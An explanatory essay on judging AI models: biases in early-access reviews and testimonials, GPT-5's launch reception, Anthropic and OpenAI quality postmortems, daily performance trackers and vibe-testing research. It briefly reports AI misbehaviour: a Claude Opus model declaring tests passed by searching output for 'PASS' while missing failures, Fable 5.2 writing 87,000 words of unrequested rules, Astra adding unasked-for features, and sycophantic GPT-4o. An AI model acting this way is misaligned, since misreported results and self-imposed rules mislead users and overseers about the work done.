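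That prompt is a reasonable way to find out what the model can do at its best, but few people spend their workday making the most impressive thing possible. Mollick's other tasks were more varied, and he checked some results more thoroughly than others. He looked for mistakes in the website that recreated W. H. Auden's literature course, both himself and with other AI systems, and found no major ones. He stopped the business experiment before learning whether the model could run the business, partly because he worried that it would sell customers something poor. So his review is fairly good evidence that Fable can write a plausible business plan, but it doesn't show whether Fable can make the $20,000 a year he had asked for.

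A writer also has to choose results that readers will enjoy. In an earlier early-access review, *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, Mollick (2026) admitted that many of Fable 5's most impressive results would interest only a small part of his audience. He linked to a social science paper that he considered the most sophisticated he had seen from an AI, and used a set of small games as the more accessible example. This choice may have made the model look less capable than he thought it was. It also means that readers see more games and fewer research papers than they would in a random sample of his tests.

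A tester's choice of topics affects the report even when the tester isn't trying to entertain. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes an enthusiastic early review by the economist Tyler Cowen, who found GPT-5 much better than o3 on topics that interest him. On launch day these included Irish coinage disputes of 1724 and the historical roots of different kinds of Buddhism. Cowen's praise is compatible with Litt's indifference, since a model can improve a lot at history and hardly at all at research mathematics.

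The publication Every reviews models as a team, which can cover more kinds of work than one person. Its review of GPT-6 Astra, Parrott's *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*, praised the model's writing, consulting work and designs. But Astra tended to add text and interface elements that the task didn't need. For example, it added a breathing exercise to one colleague's cosy island without being asked. The team still preferred Fable 5.1 for complicated apps.

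One of Every's results came from something like a blind test. Astra wrote the first draft of the review, and Dan Shipper, another member of the team, thought Parrott had written it. This is weak evidence because it involves only one draft and one reader, and Every would have had less reason to mention a draft that fooled nobody. Still, Shipper didn't know a model was involved, so his opinion of OpenAI can't have influenced his judgement.

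Regular access hasn't made all of Every's reviews favorable. In the summaries on its list of reviews, Every wrote of one new Anthropic model that "every use case has a cheaper, faster, or smarter alternative", and that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol do well on clearly limited tasks but lack the judgement for the work the team most wants help with. It found Claude Opus 5 "frustrating in practice" because the model's best work often required users to tear down the systems they already had.

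Every has a commercial interest in early access, because it sells subscriptions partly on the promise of in-depth reviews on release day and could hardly write those without it. It also sells its own AI tools and trains companies to use AI, as the promotions in Every's *The AI Model Flood* show. This gives it a reason to keep readers excited about AI in general, but no obvious reason to favour one developer over another.

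Every also varies how much testing it does before giving a verdict. It based one review on 24 hours of use and another on weeks, and for at least one comparison it had people judge the results blind. These details are worth looking for because a one-line verdict sounds just as confident after a day of use as after several weeks.

### How praise becomes a testimonial

For testimonials, the developer chooses both whom to invite and which sentences to publish. Anthropic's account of the Opus 4.6 launch shows some of what happens between invitation and publication, because it contains both the customers' descriptions of their tests and the shorter quotations that resulted.

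At bolt.new, which makes software for building apps, one developer had a chart bug that the previous Claude model had failed to fix in more than five attempts. Opus 4.6 traced it on the first try to eight simultaneous searches and other queries that bypassed their rate limit. Later in the article, bolt.new's vice president of marketing says that Opus 4.6 diagnosed "bugs" on the first try that earlier models had failed to fix, and that the jump in reasoning depth is real. The article describes only one such bug, though there may have been others.

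Success on a problem that defeated the old model is also less impressive than it sounds when many people are testing. Suppose that ten customers each bring one such bug, and that the new model is no better than the old one, with a 20% chance of fixing this kind of bug on any attempt. The chance that at least one customer sees it work the first time is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

The developer can then quote that customer and leave out the other nine. The technical details from bolt.new are more convincing than the first-try success alone, because another engineer could check whether the diagnosis was right and how hard it was to find.

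Anthropic acknowledges in the same article that not all of the feedback was glowing, but it quotes no specific criticism of Opus 4.6. The closest is a Shopify engineer's remark that this was one of the first early-access periods in which he had no substantial feedback to give, so he presumably had complaints about earlier models. Customers also have their own reasons to be positive in public, since companies like bolt.new and Lovable sell products that run on these models, and a testimonial advertises the customer as well as Anthropic.

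The launch post for Fable 5.2 gives even less detail. Anthropic cites unnamed "testers" for its claim of clearer writing but doesn't say how many there were, what they compared or whether any disagreed. The claim could be based on a careful blind comparison or on the views of a few pleased customers.

Mowshowitz noticed that the first group of testimonials in the same post praised Mythos 5.2, the restricted version that most readers can't use. He also thought AI wrote the statements, but he gave no evidence, and a customer may fully agree with a text that a model drafted. If he is right, though, readers can't judge how the customer felt from the warmth of the wording, and only the specific facts are useful.

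News outlets can repeat quotations without their context. TechRadar began its headline on Fable 5.2 with *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, and a reader can't tell from the headline who said it or what the speaker had tried.

### What research on product reviews adds

Reviews of ordinary products have a related problem, because the people who buy something first are rarely typical of those who buy it later. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, built a model of this that became Li and Hitt's 2008 article in a research journal. They assume that every review is truthful. In their model, the value of a product to customer i is

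$$U_i = x_i + \tau q_i - p$$

Here x is how much the customer likes what is visible before buying, such as a book's author. The variable q is the quality the customer finds after buying, τ is the importance of that quality, and p is the price. Both x and q lie between 0 and 1, and x is spread evenly over that range.

Before there are any reviews, everyone expects the same quality, so only customers whose x is above some threshold t buy the product. Their average x is (1 + t)/2, while the average for all customers is 1/2. If customers who like the author also tend to like the book, the early ratings will be too high. With a correlation of ρ between x and q, the average early rating differs from the opinion of the whole population by

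$$\text{bias} = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_q}{\sigma_x}\cdot\frac{t}{2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of each quantity, about 0.29 for x.

Suppose only the keenest fifth of customers buy early (t = 0.8), ρ is 0.5 and the standard deviation of q is 0.2. The early ratings will be too high by 0.14, or 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. If only the keenest hundredth buy early, the bias grows to just 1.7 points. Halving ρ would halve the bias. So if the early reviewers are the keenest customers, how closely keenness is linked to liking the product matters more than whether the group is small or fairly large.

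The bias can also go the other way. Li and Hitt expect early buyers of a video game to be enthusiasts who forgive its faults, so its ratings should start high and fall. They expect early buyers of some commercial software to be especially sensitive to defects, so ratings there should start low and rise. After testing these ideas on a large sample of books sold by Amazon, they suggest that early fans may explain why the ratings of most products fall over time, and they report evidence that later buyers don't fully correct for the bias in early ratings.

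The basic mechanism should apply to AI models too, but the numbers don't. Book buyers select themselves, though Li and Hitt suggest that companies could use prices, advertising or product design to attract early customers who are likely to be positive. An AI developer has a more direct method, since it chooses its early testers and can read their earlier reviews before inviting them.

Unlike a book, an AI model can also change after its first users review it. If opinions of a model get worse after the launch, the later users may have different tastes, or they may be using a different version. We can't tell which from the decline alone, and in the case of GPT-5 both probably contributed.

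Readers of a long AI review can correct for the writer's tastes more easily than people who see only an average star rating. They can skip the praise for autonomous coding if they never write code. Regular readers may also know that a particular reviewer loves ambitious projects or is strict about prose. Every's summary of the first Mythos-class model helped readers make this correction by calling the model "overpowered" for everyone except power users.

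Li and Hitt also cite a theoretical result by the economist Chrysanthos Dellarocas showing that reviews can remain informative even when companies manipulate them, because the makers of the best products have the most to gain from doing so. By the same reasoning, a developer that gives many critics early access probably has some confidence in its model. But this doesn't help much in choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic, because both give people early access.

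### What early testers notice

The best reason to read early reports is that some faults take days to appear. Mollick had Fable 5.2 direct a group of AI agents that built 328 three-dimensional virtual worlds in the first two days. 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026) recounts that he then told the model to stop making new worlds and polish the ones it had. He later sent other agents to investigate, and they found that the model had set up a bureaucracy for the job, with 87,000 words of rules.

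Nobody who started using Fable 5.2 on launch day could have seen this by the evening, and a benchmark with short tasks wouldn't have shown it. Anyone who plans to leave the model working alone for a week would also find it useful to know. Mollick found smaller faults in the Auden project. The first version of the course was accurate but dull, the second was too childish, and the model interpreted poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but noticed none of them itself.

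These criticisms are more convincing than the praise around them, because a tester who hopes to be invited again has little to gain from inventing a fault. But a few complaints can make a reviewer look independent, so including some criticism doesn't show that a review is balanced. Developers also keep changing preview models, so it is worth testing the released version for any specific fault reported in a preview.

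Early praise sometimes holds up. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Mollick, who had early access, called it a real leap over every model he had used before. On the same day, Willison, who didn't have early access, called it "something of a beast" and had trouble finding tasks it couldn't do. Their agreement makes it unlikely that Mollick's enthusiasm came mainly from having early access. It doesn't show that an occasional user would be as impressed, because both are enthusiasts who use these models a lot.

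Comparisons on a specific kind of task are also often useful, particularly when the same people used both models. Parrott's preference for Fable 5.1 over Astra on complicated apps can help someone who builds such apps, but calling Astra brilliant doesn't help anyone choose a model. It also helps when testers say what they left out. Mollick tested Fable 5 on everything except security, because its safeguards essentially prevented such work, so a security team can't use his review to judge the model's value to them.

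Prompts stay useful the longest because readers can try them on the released model. When Turner adapted Mollick's request for the most impressive thing possible, Fable 5.2 made a web page instead of another film. The page turns a sentence into DNA code, breaks the code into short pieces with errors and tries to put it back together. It includes several examples that work and one that obviously fails. Turner published the source code, so anyone can inspect what the released model produced.

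## What users report after release and what explains it

Once a model is public, the developer no longer decides who tries it and writes about it. The public can then think much less of the model than the early testers did, as happened with GPT-5 in August 2025. The testers may have overrated the model. Users may also be reacting to the product around it, to the loss of an older model they liked, or to marketing that promised too much. Angry people may also be more likely to post than satisfied ones. The same explanations come up months later, when users complain that a model they used to like has become worse.

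### The reception of GPT-5

According to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, GPT-5 scored well on benchmarks and several early testers praised it, but users soon posted its simple mistakes in mathematics and geography and complained that it struggled with basic tasks.

In ChatGPT, the name GPT-5 covered several models. One answered quickly, and another, GPT-5 Thinking, reasoned first. A router chose between them for each message. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the router had broken for part of a day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber".

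An invented example illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose the reasoning model solves 90% of a user's problems, the fast model solves 50%, and the router normally sends a third of the problems to the reasoning model. Together, the two models solve about 63%. If the router fails and sends everything to the fast model, that falls to 50%, although neither model has changed.

Even when it worked, the router made GPT-5 hard to judge. It treated one problem that Mollick tried as easy about two thirds of the time. He warned that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, possibly within one conversation. *GPT-5s Are Alive* points out that it was often unclear whether a reaction concerned the fast model, the reasoning model or the router. Two users could therefore give opposite but accurate accounts of GPT-5 because different models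 had answered them.

ChatGPT's router doesn't explain every complaint about inconsistency. Edwin Hayward compared writing code with GPT-5 to a lottery, and he was using the programming interface, which doesn't involve the router.

| Cause of complaints | What happened | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Many users found the fast version no better than GPT-4o, and curt | Promised to make it warmer |
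| The router | It failed on launch day and often chose the fast model for hard questions | Adjusted how it chooses, and let users see which model had answered |
| Limits | Users could send few messages to the reasoning model | Raised the limit to 3,000 a week for paying users |
| Loss of older models | GPT-4o and others disappeared without warning | Restored GPT-4o for paying users |
| Expectations | Altman had promised even free users the equivalent of PhD-level intelligence | – |

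Only the first row is about the model itself. Reactions were more consistent when users named the version they meant. Many experienced users thought GPT-5 Thinking was a real improvement on o3, though some, like Litt in mathematics, saw little difference. Opinions of the fast version ranged from a huge upgrade for the typical user to slightly worse than GPT-4o.

Users reacted most strongly to losing GPT-4o. Platformer quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes by a user who said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Other users had lost a working routine. These losses were real, but they aren't evidence that GPT-5 was less capable, because someone can miss an old model even if the new one is better at every task. Some users did compare the models' abilities, saying that GPT-4o was better at creative writing.

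Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, thought the protests were what one would expect if OpenAI had made its model less flattering and manipulative. That could explain some of the protests, given how much users had liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update a few months earlier, but not all of them, since many people who didn't want flattery also found GPT-5 unpleasant to talk to.

Marketing affected how users judged GPT-5, but not the answers it gave them. Wildeford thought the model was in line with the trend in AI progress and should disappoint only people with unrealistic expectations. OpenAI had done a lot to create those expectations through the name, the long wait and the talk of PhD-level intelligence. Axios adds that GPT-5 was best at coding, which gives ordinary users fewer results they want to share than, for example, a new image generator does.

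By Sunday, three days after the launch, OpenAI had reversed or promised to reverse most of the decisions behind the complaints. Because so much changed at once, a later improvement in users' opinions can't show which cause had mattered most.

An informal website let people compare answers from GPT-5 and GPT-4o without knowing which model wrote each one. This removed the effects of brand, launch publicity and router faults. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz reports choosing GPT-5 11 times and GPT-4o nine times. If he had picked at random, a split at least that uneven would occur 82% of the time. He would have needed a split of at least 15 to 5 for statistical significance.

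He was also an unusual judge, since he normally avoided GPT-4o and usually hated both answers. More votes would reduce the chance error but wouldn't make the sample representative, because people who seek out such a test are probably more interested in AI than most ChatGPT users. The test also compares single answers to someone else's questions, so it doesn't measure the loss GPT-4o's admirers described, which was of a familiar personality over months of conversation. Still, a near-even split is hard to reconcile with the claim that GPT-5's answers were obviously worse.

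Mowshowitz predicted that people would be happy with GPT-5 once the initial reaction had passed. There are some signs that he was right about experienced users. His followers were roughly evenly split in the first week, and he moved a substantial part of his work from Claude to ChatGPT. Willison still considered GPT-5 excellent at the end of August. Such users commonly thought it was a good model but not a great one. Their opinions are not evidence of whether people who had lost a companion in GPT-4o came to like its successor.

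### Who posts

In the first week after GPT-5's release, early testers were mostly positive about it, Mowshowitz's followers were divided, and ChatGPT's forum on Reddit was full of angry posts. None of these groups is a random sample of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

Research on product ratings gives some idea of how voluntary posting distorts the picture of opinion. In *Overcoming the J-Shaped Distribution of Product Reviews*, Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2009) examined why Amazon products typically get many five-star ratings, some one-star ratings and few in between, which forms a J shape on a chart. They argued that people mostly buy things they expect to like, which adds high ratings, and that people with moderate opinions often don't bother to write a review. When everyone in an experiment had to rate a product, moderate opinions were much more common.

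The second reason probably applies to AI models as well. The table uses invented numbers for 10,000 users of a new model.

| Opinion | Users | Chance of posting | Posts | Share of all posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate it | 500 | 20% | 100 | 39% |
| Dislike it | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 8% |
| Neutral | 4,000 | 0.5% | 20 | 8% |
| Like it | 3,500 | 1% | 35 | 14% |
| Love it | 1,000 | 8% | 80 | 31% |

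Three times as many users have a positive opinion of the model as a negative one, but slightly more posts are negative than positive. The 5% of users who hate the model write 39% of the posts.

The first reason may not apply when a company replaces a model in a product people already use. OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to GPT-5 whether they wanted it or not, whereas people who buy a book have chosen it. So we should expect the reception of a forced replacement to be more negative than typical product ratings, even if the new model is equally good.

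Forums and news sites then select again from what people post. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collected complaints from the discussion site Hacker News during the first two days after Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026. Users there called it "absolutely horrendous" and said that Anthropic had removed a useful view of the model's reasoning. The same week, Fable 5.1 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index. The AI Downside exists to document AI's downsides, so readers can't tell from it how common the complaints were, though it does mention that other users defended the releases.

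Even so, some complaints were specific enough to be useful. One was that a Claude Opus model ran a set of software tests, searched the output for the word "PASS" and missed the tests that failed.

### Three faults in Claude in 2025

Claude users who said in August and September 2025 that the model had become worse were right, although such complaints also raise the suspicion that only people with bad luck are posting. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run its models.

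| Fault | Started | What it did | Models affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routing error | August 5 | Sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Made very unlikely words likely, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, or code contained syntax errors | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Faulty word selection | August 25 | Sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration | Haiku 3.5, and probably Opus 3 and some of Sonnet 4 |

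The third fault was the hardest to find. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks one from the most probable. On some of Anthropic's chips, parts of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different parts could rank different tokens highest, and the most probable token could be dropped from the choices. Engineers had worked around a related problem in December 2024. In August they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. Whether this fault appeared depended on factors such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

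The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error much more common. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of users affected can be much higher than the share of requests because each user sends many. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one error. In practice, once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages usually went there too, so some people had a long run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. The error rate also varied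 by service. The fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and less than 0.0004% on Google's, so an outside tester who used Google's cloud would almost certainly have missed it.

Anthropic's own tests missed what users had noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. A benchmark that checks only the final result counts this as a success, even though a user watching Claude work would see the mistake. The tests also didn't run continuously on the systems that served customers. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The reports seemed to contradict each other because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers.

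On September 9, Anthropic acknowledged two faults in a notice collected in *Model output quality* (2025) and thanked users for their detailed reports. It described the share of affected Sonnet 4 requests as small, although that share had peaked at 16%. Anthropic had found the third fault by the time it published its full account on September 17, six weeks after the first fault began.

Many users had suspected that Anthropic was secretly saving money by running a cheaper version of the model at busy times. Anthropic denied this: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Willison, in *Anthropic*, welcomed the detailed explanation but thought the company's reputation for reliability had been noticeably damaged. Outsiders can't check the denial directly, but the technical account fits the reported symptoms well, since a cheaper model wouldn't normally put Thai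 characters in an English answer.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Complaints about Claude returned in March 2026, this time mostly from programmers using Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in its products. Anthropic says the changes did not affect the programming interface.

| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
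| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Claude thought less unless the user changed the setting |
| Deleting old reasoning when a user returned after an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Cheaper and faster restarts | A bug kept deleting reasoning at every later step, so Claude forgot why it had done things |
| An instruction to write very short messages | April 16 to April 20 | Less wordy answers | Worse code, with a 3% drop on one evaluation |

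The second fault, like ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, discarded the model's private reasoning between steps. Anthropic believes this fault also explains why some customers used up their allowances faster than expected.

Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't reproduce the problems in its tests or in its employees' use of Claude Code. Many of its staff weren't using the same version of the program as customers. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the forgetting bug hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, which an automated test would be unlikely to include. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the short-message instruction. Anthropic saw the 3% drop only after it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests.

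According to LeadDev, about seven weeks passed between the first change and Anthropic's public explanation. During that time, the company could truthfully say that it couldn't find a fault, even though its customers' complaints were correct. Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses and that several had cancelled their subscriptions.

The first change also complicates Anthropic's assurance that it never intentionally degrades its models. Anthropic had deliberately reduced how much Claude thought by default, after tests found that this slightly lowered intelligence but made waits much shorter. It told users about the change in the program and let them adjust the setting, but most kept the default. The assurance was literally true because the model was the same, but customers who said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent were also right.

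Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, backed her complaint with unusually detailed evidence by publishing an analysis of Claude Code logs from January to March. According to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), the analysis covered 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as reading or editing a file. Logs are better evidence than memory because they record what the model did in the earlier months. But they can't show whether the work became harder. The changes Anthropic confirmed began on March 4, so they can't explain any decline in the logs before then.

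### The Codex investigation

An investigation can also end without finding a main cause. In autumn 2025, more and more users said that OpenAI's Codex was getting worse. The company assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full-time, moved all its employees to the same setup as customers and examined more than 100 reports a day. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the company found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline.

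OpenAI did find several small problems. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI stopped using it. Codex sometimes deleted and recreated a file after failing to edit it, which was risky if something interrupted it halfway. Another bug made answers switch language in the middle of a sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, but in a million sessions that could still mean up to 2,500 with the bug, enough to produce many complaints on forums.

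Users were also connecting Codex to more outside tools, and a growing share of sessions became so long that the program had to replace the conversation with a summary. OpenAI's tests confirmed that results got worse the more often this happened within a session. Someone whose sessions became longer over the autumn could have got worse results from the same model.

OpenAI was judging its own product and had an interest in finding no major fault, but it published so many embarrassing details that a cover-up seems unlikely. It also tested older versions of the Codex program and found equal performance on several evaluations, which is useful evidence. But rerunning an old program can't recreate the servers as they were weeks earlier, so OpenAI could have missed a temporary fault like Anthropic's.

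### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Some apparent declines come from what a test counts as a failure. The best-known example is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether certain numbers were prime. In the paper's first edition, accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less intelligent.

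Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, noticed that all the numbers in the test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), they repeated it with numbers that weren't. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't. The March version would therefore score much higher on a list of primes, even though neither version was really checking the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability.

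Chen, Zaharia and Zou later used a mixture of prime and composite numbers. The March version got 84% right and the June version 51%, a much smaller decline than in the first edition. If half the numbers were prime, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, about the same as the June version. They attributed part of the decline to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. It might still have been able to do so with a different prompt.

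The paper's coding test had a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as code without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. A person could easily remove the marks, but a company's software that passed GPT-4's answers directly to another program would have stopped working.

The objection is right about intelligence, but users also have reason to care about behaviour. If a familiar prompt stops working, the product is worse for that user until someone rewrites the prompt. Professional users of GPT-4o made a similar complaint when OpenAI replaced it.

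### What daily trackers can detect

Several people now run the same tests every day to settle arguments about whether models have become worse. MarginLab gives Claude Code 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of real programming problems, and publishes the share it solves. MarginLab uses the ordinary Claude Code program, so a change in either the model or the software around it can affect the result. The viral claim that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed" was based on a comparison of tests of different sizes. Using the same size of test every day avoids this mistake.

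The main limitation is that results can change by chance. A change counts as significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, the threshold used in Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA scores, and the standard error is large when there are few tasks.

Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* reports that Opus 4.6's usual pass rate was about 54%. The table compares thresholds calculated from that rate with those that *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports from the tracker. The last column gives the drop that the tracker would detect 80% of the time. All figures are in percentage points.

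| Period | Tasks | Tracker's threshold | Calculated threshold | Drop detected 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day | 50 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 19.7 |
| One week | 350 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

A single day's result can therefore reveal only a very large drop in performance. Suppose Anthropic's routing error had sent 16% of a tracker's tasks to the wrong servers for a whole day, and every one of them had failed. The pass rate would have dropped from 54% to about 45%, which is well within normal daily variation. At the error's original rate of 0.8%, the drop would have been less than half a point, too small to detect even with four weeks of results.

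A tracker would also have had difficulty detecting the faults of spring 2026. The instruction to write short messages lasted four days, enough for a tracker to run 200 tasks. The smallest drop it could detect with that many tasks is about 7 points, but Anthropic measured a 3% drop. A tracker would probably never trigger the forgetting bug, because it doesn't leave a session idle for an hour. The lower default effort lasted almost five weeks, long enough for a tracker to detect a loss of about 4 points.

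In late January 2026, MarginLab's tracker reported a statistically significant drop of about 4 points over a month. A co-author of the original SWE-bench benchmark objected, in a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage, that running 50 tasks once a day was too little. He would run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Five runs would lower the daily threshold for statistical significance to about 2.5 points. At Anthropic's usage prices, 50 tasks a day would cost roughly $100 to $150, so his version would cost at least $3,000 a day.

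His objection is strongest for the daily figures, since a month of results includes about 1,500 attempts. He also warned that overloaded servers could affect the score. Another commenter replied that a tracker should detect that kind of decline. Both positions are reasonable, because he wants to know whether the model has changed, while the other commenter wants to know whether customers are getting worse results. A pass rate alone can't distinguish a change in the model from other causes of worse results.

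The thresholds may be too high for a tracker that uses the same 50 tasks every day, because its scores vary less by chance. If the model has an even chance of passing each of 20 tasks and always gets the same result on the rest, the daily threshold falls from 13.8 points to 8.8. But such a tracker might miss a decline on other kinds of work.

People who check a tracker every day will also see false alarms. At the 5% level, a stable model should produce about five statistically significant changes in 95 days, roughly half of them drops. In Brown's chart, each bar runs from one day's pass rate to the next day's, as on a stock chart. With 50 tasks a day, the difference between two days has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so most of the bars would reflect only chance.

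### Why a stable model can seem worse

Users make their own comparisons with far fewer tasks than a tracker uses, and usually without keeping records. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of a person's tasks and the person gives it ten a day. It will fail at least half of them on about 3% of days. Among 100,000 such users, more than 3,000 will see this happen on any given day. Each can truthfully report that a model that used to work well has suddenly become unreliable.

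The tasks also tend to become harder. People who have learned to trust a model give it more ambitious work, and a software project grows while they work on it. If a model solves 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and the share of hard tasks rises from 20% to 50%, its success rate falls from 82% to 70%. A developer in the Hacker News discussion added that users often think they are repeating the same task, even though the program has grown. Users may also have stopped writing the careful instructions that helped at first.

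People also remember a new model's most impressive answers better than its ordinary ones, which makes the comparison more unfair. As with the best of ten benchmark runs, the best of ten earlier answers will beat a single answer today ten times in eleven, even if the average quality hasn't changed. Novelty fades too. Another commenter compared this to the honeymoon-hangover effect, a term from research on job changes, where people are more satisfied at first and then less. Users may need weeks to learn what kinds of mistakes an AI model makes, and then notice them often.

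These explanations are plausible, but the discussion is a collection of opinions, not a study of Claude's users. They also can't prove any particular complaint wrong, since a user's tasks can become harder in the same week that a company breaks its product.

The developer, who runs a consumer product built on language models, offered evidence that expectations affect what users see. He said he had several times announced an improvement that, because of a mistake, had not reached his customers, and that they immediately wrote in to praise the return of the old performance.

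## How to compare models fairly oneself

Someone who tries a new model right after reading its launch post can easily judge it by their expectations, as customers do when they praise an update they never received. A personal test is still worth running because no benchmark consists of the tester's own work, but it needs some protection against expectations and luck.

### How people test models by feel

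Vibe-testing means trying one's own prompts on a model and judging the answers by one's own criteria. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied how people do this and then tried to automate it. They surveyed 51 volunteers from X and Reddit, most of them technical people who use AI every day. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested a model. Among those who answered a question about benchmarks, 86% had used a model that felt significantly better or worse than its scores suggested.

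The questionnaire was titled "Vibe-Testing AI Systems", so it probably attracted people who already vibe-tested models. Their impressions also seem to differ from benchmark results only occasionally. Half of those who answered a question about how closely their impressions matched published scores chose 5 or 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Most of the volunteers tried tasks from their own work (73%) and compared answers from different models (65%). Fewer ran the same prompt more than once (39%) or had a consistent set of prompts (10%), which would have made their results more reliable, and 51% improvised.

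Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons: 20 YouTube videos, 10 Reddit threads and 10 blog posts or news articles. Each had to name a model, describe at least one concrete test and include a subjective judgement. The researchers used two AI models, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to extract the individual tests, and then checked the results. They picked the comparisons for variety, so the collection shows what kinds of test people run but not how common each kind is.

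Vibe-testing, as defined from the survey and the reports, is an evaluation in which people adapt both the prompts and the criteria to themselves. Prompts differ in things like difficulty, context and how much they leave unsaid. Criteria include correctness, clarity, tone and how well an answer fits the person's work. Two people can therefore prefer different models without either being wrong.

### An experiment with imaginary users

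To test whether this personal choice changes which model wins, Itzhak and colleagues wrote profiles of four imaginary programmers. Each profile describes what the person wants and weights seven qualities of an answer from 1 to 5. For example, the beginner student gives clarity a 5 and fit with existing work a 2, while the advanced developer gives clarity a 3 and fit with existing work a 5.

The researchers took 100 problems from MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python tasks, and had GPT-5.1 rewrite each one as different users might ask it. One original asks for a function that checks whether two numbers differ at exactly one bit. The beginner's version also asks for an explanation that assumes only basic Python, laid out for copying into a notebook. The developer's version asks for the finished code and a very brief note. As a control, they also made rewrites that changed the wording but added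 nothing about the user.

Two models then answered every version. If only one model's code passed the benchmark's tests, that model won. Otherwise, AI judges read the answers in both orders and compared them from the imaginary user's point of view. The researchers combined the verdicts using that user's weights. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model.

| Imaginary user | Original prompts | Control rewrites | Personalised prompts |
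| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The control rewrites hardly changed the results, so rewording alone didn't cause the reversal for the beginner. Both models solved about 94% of the original problems, so the judges were mostly comparing presentation. GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers and gpt-oss-20b long, tutor-like ones. The original prompts didn't ask for an explanation, so the judges thought a beginner would prefer the model that gave one anyway. When the prompts asked for an explanation, GPT-5.1 gave one too. The developer's preference for GPT-5.1 also shrank, probably because gpt-oss-20b could be brief when asked.

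A tester who pastes in a bare question and gets an answer that is too short has learned about the model's default style, which one more sentence in the prompt might change. Even when the researchers only changed "Write a function" to something like "Write a simple function", GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner rose from 3% to 16%.

Personalising the prompts doesn't always change the result. Qwen3-32B won 54% of the beginner's comparisons against Qwen3-14B, a smaller version of the same model, whether or not the prompts were personalised.

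The size of the effect is uncertain because AI models did the judging. Two of the three judges in the match between GPT-5.1 and gpt-oss-20b were the competing models themselves. Counting only the third judge's votes lowers GPT-5.1's win rate with the developer's personalised prompts from 58% to 40%, so which model the developer favours depends on the judge. The beginner's result still reverses, from 7% to 72%, which suggests that this reversal is fairly robust.

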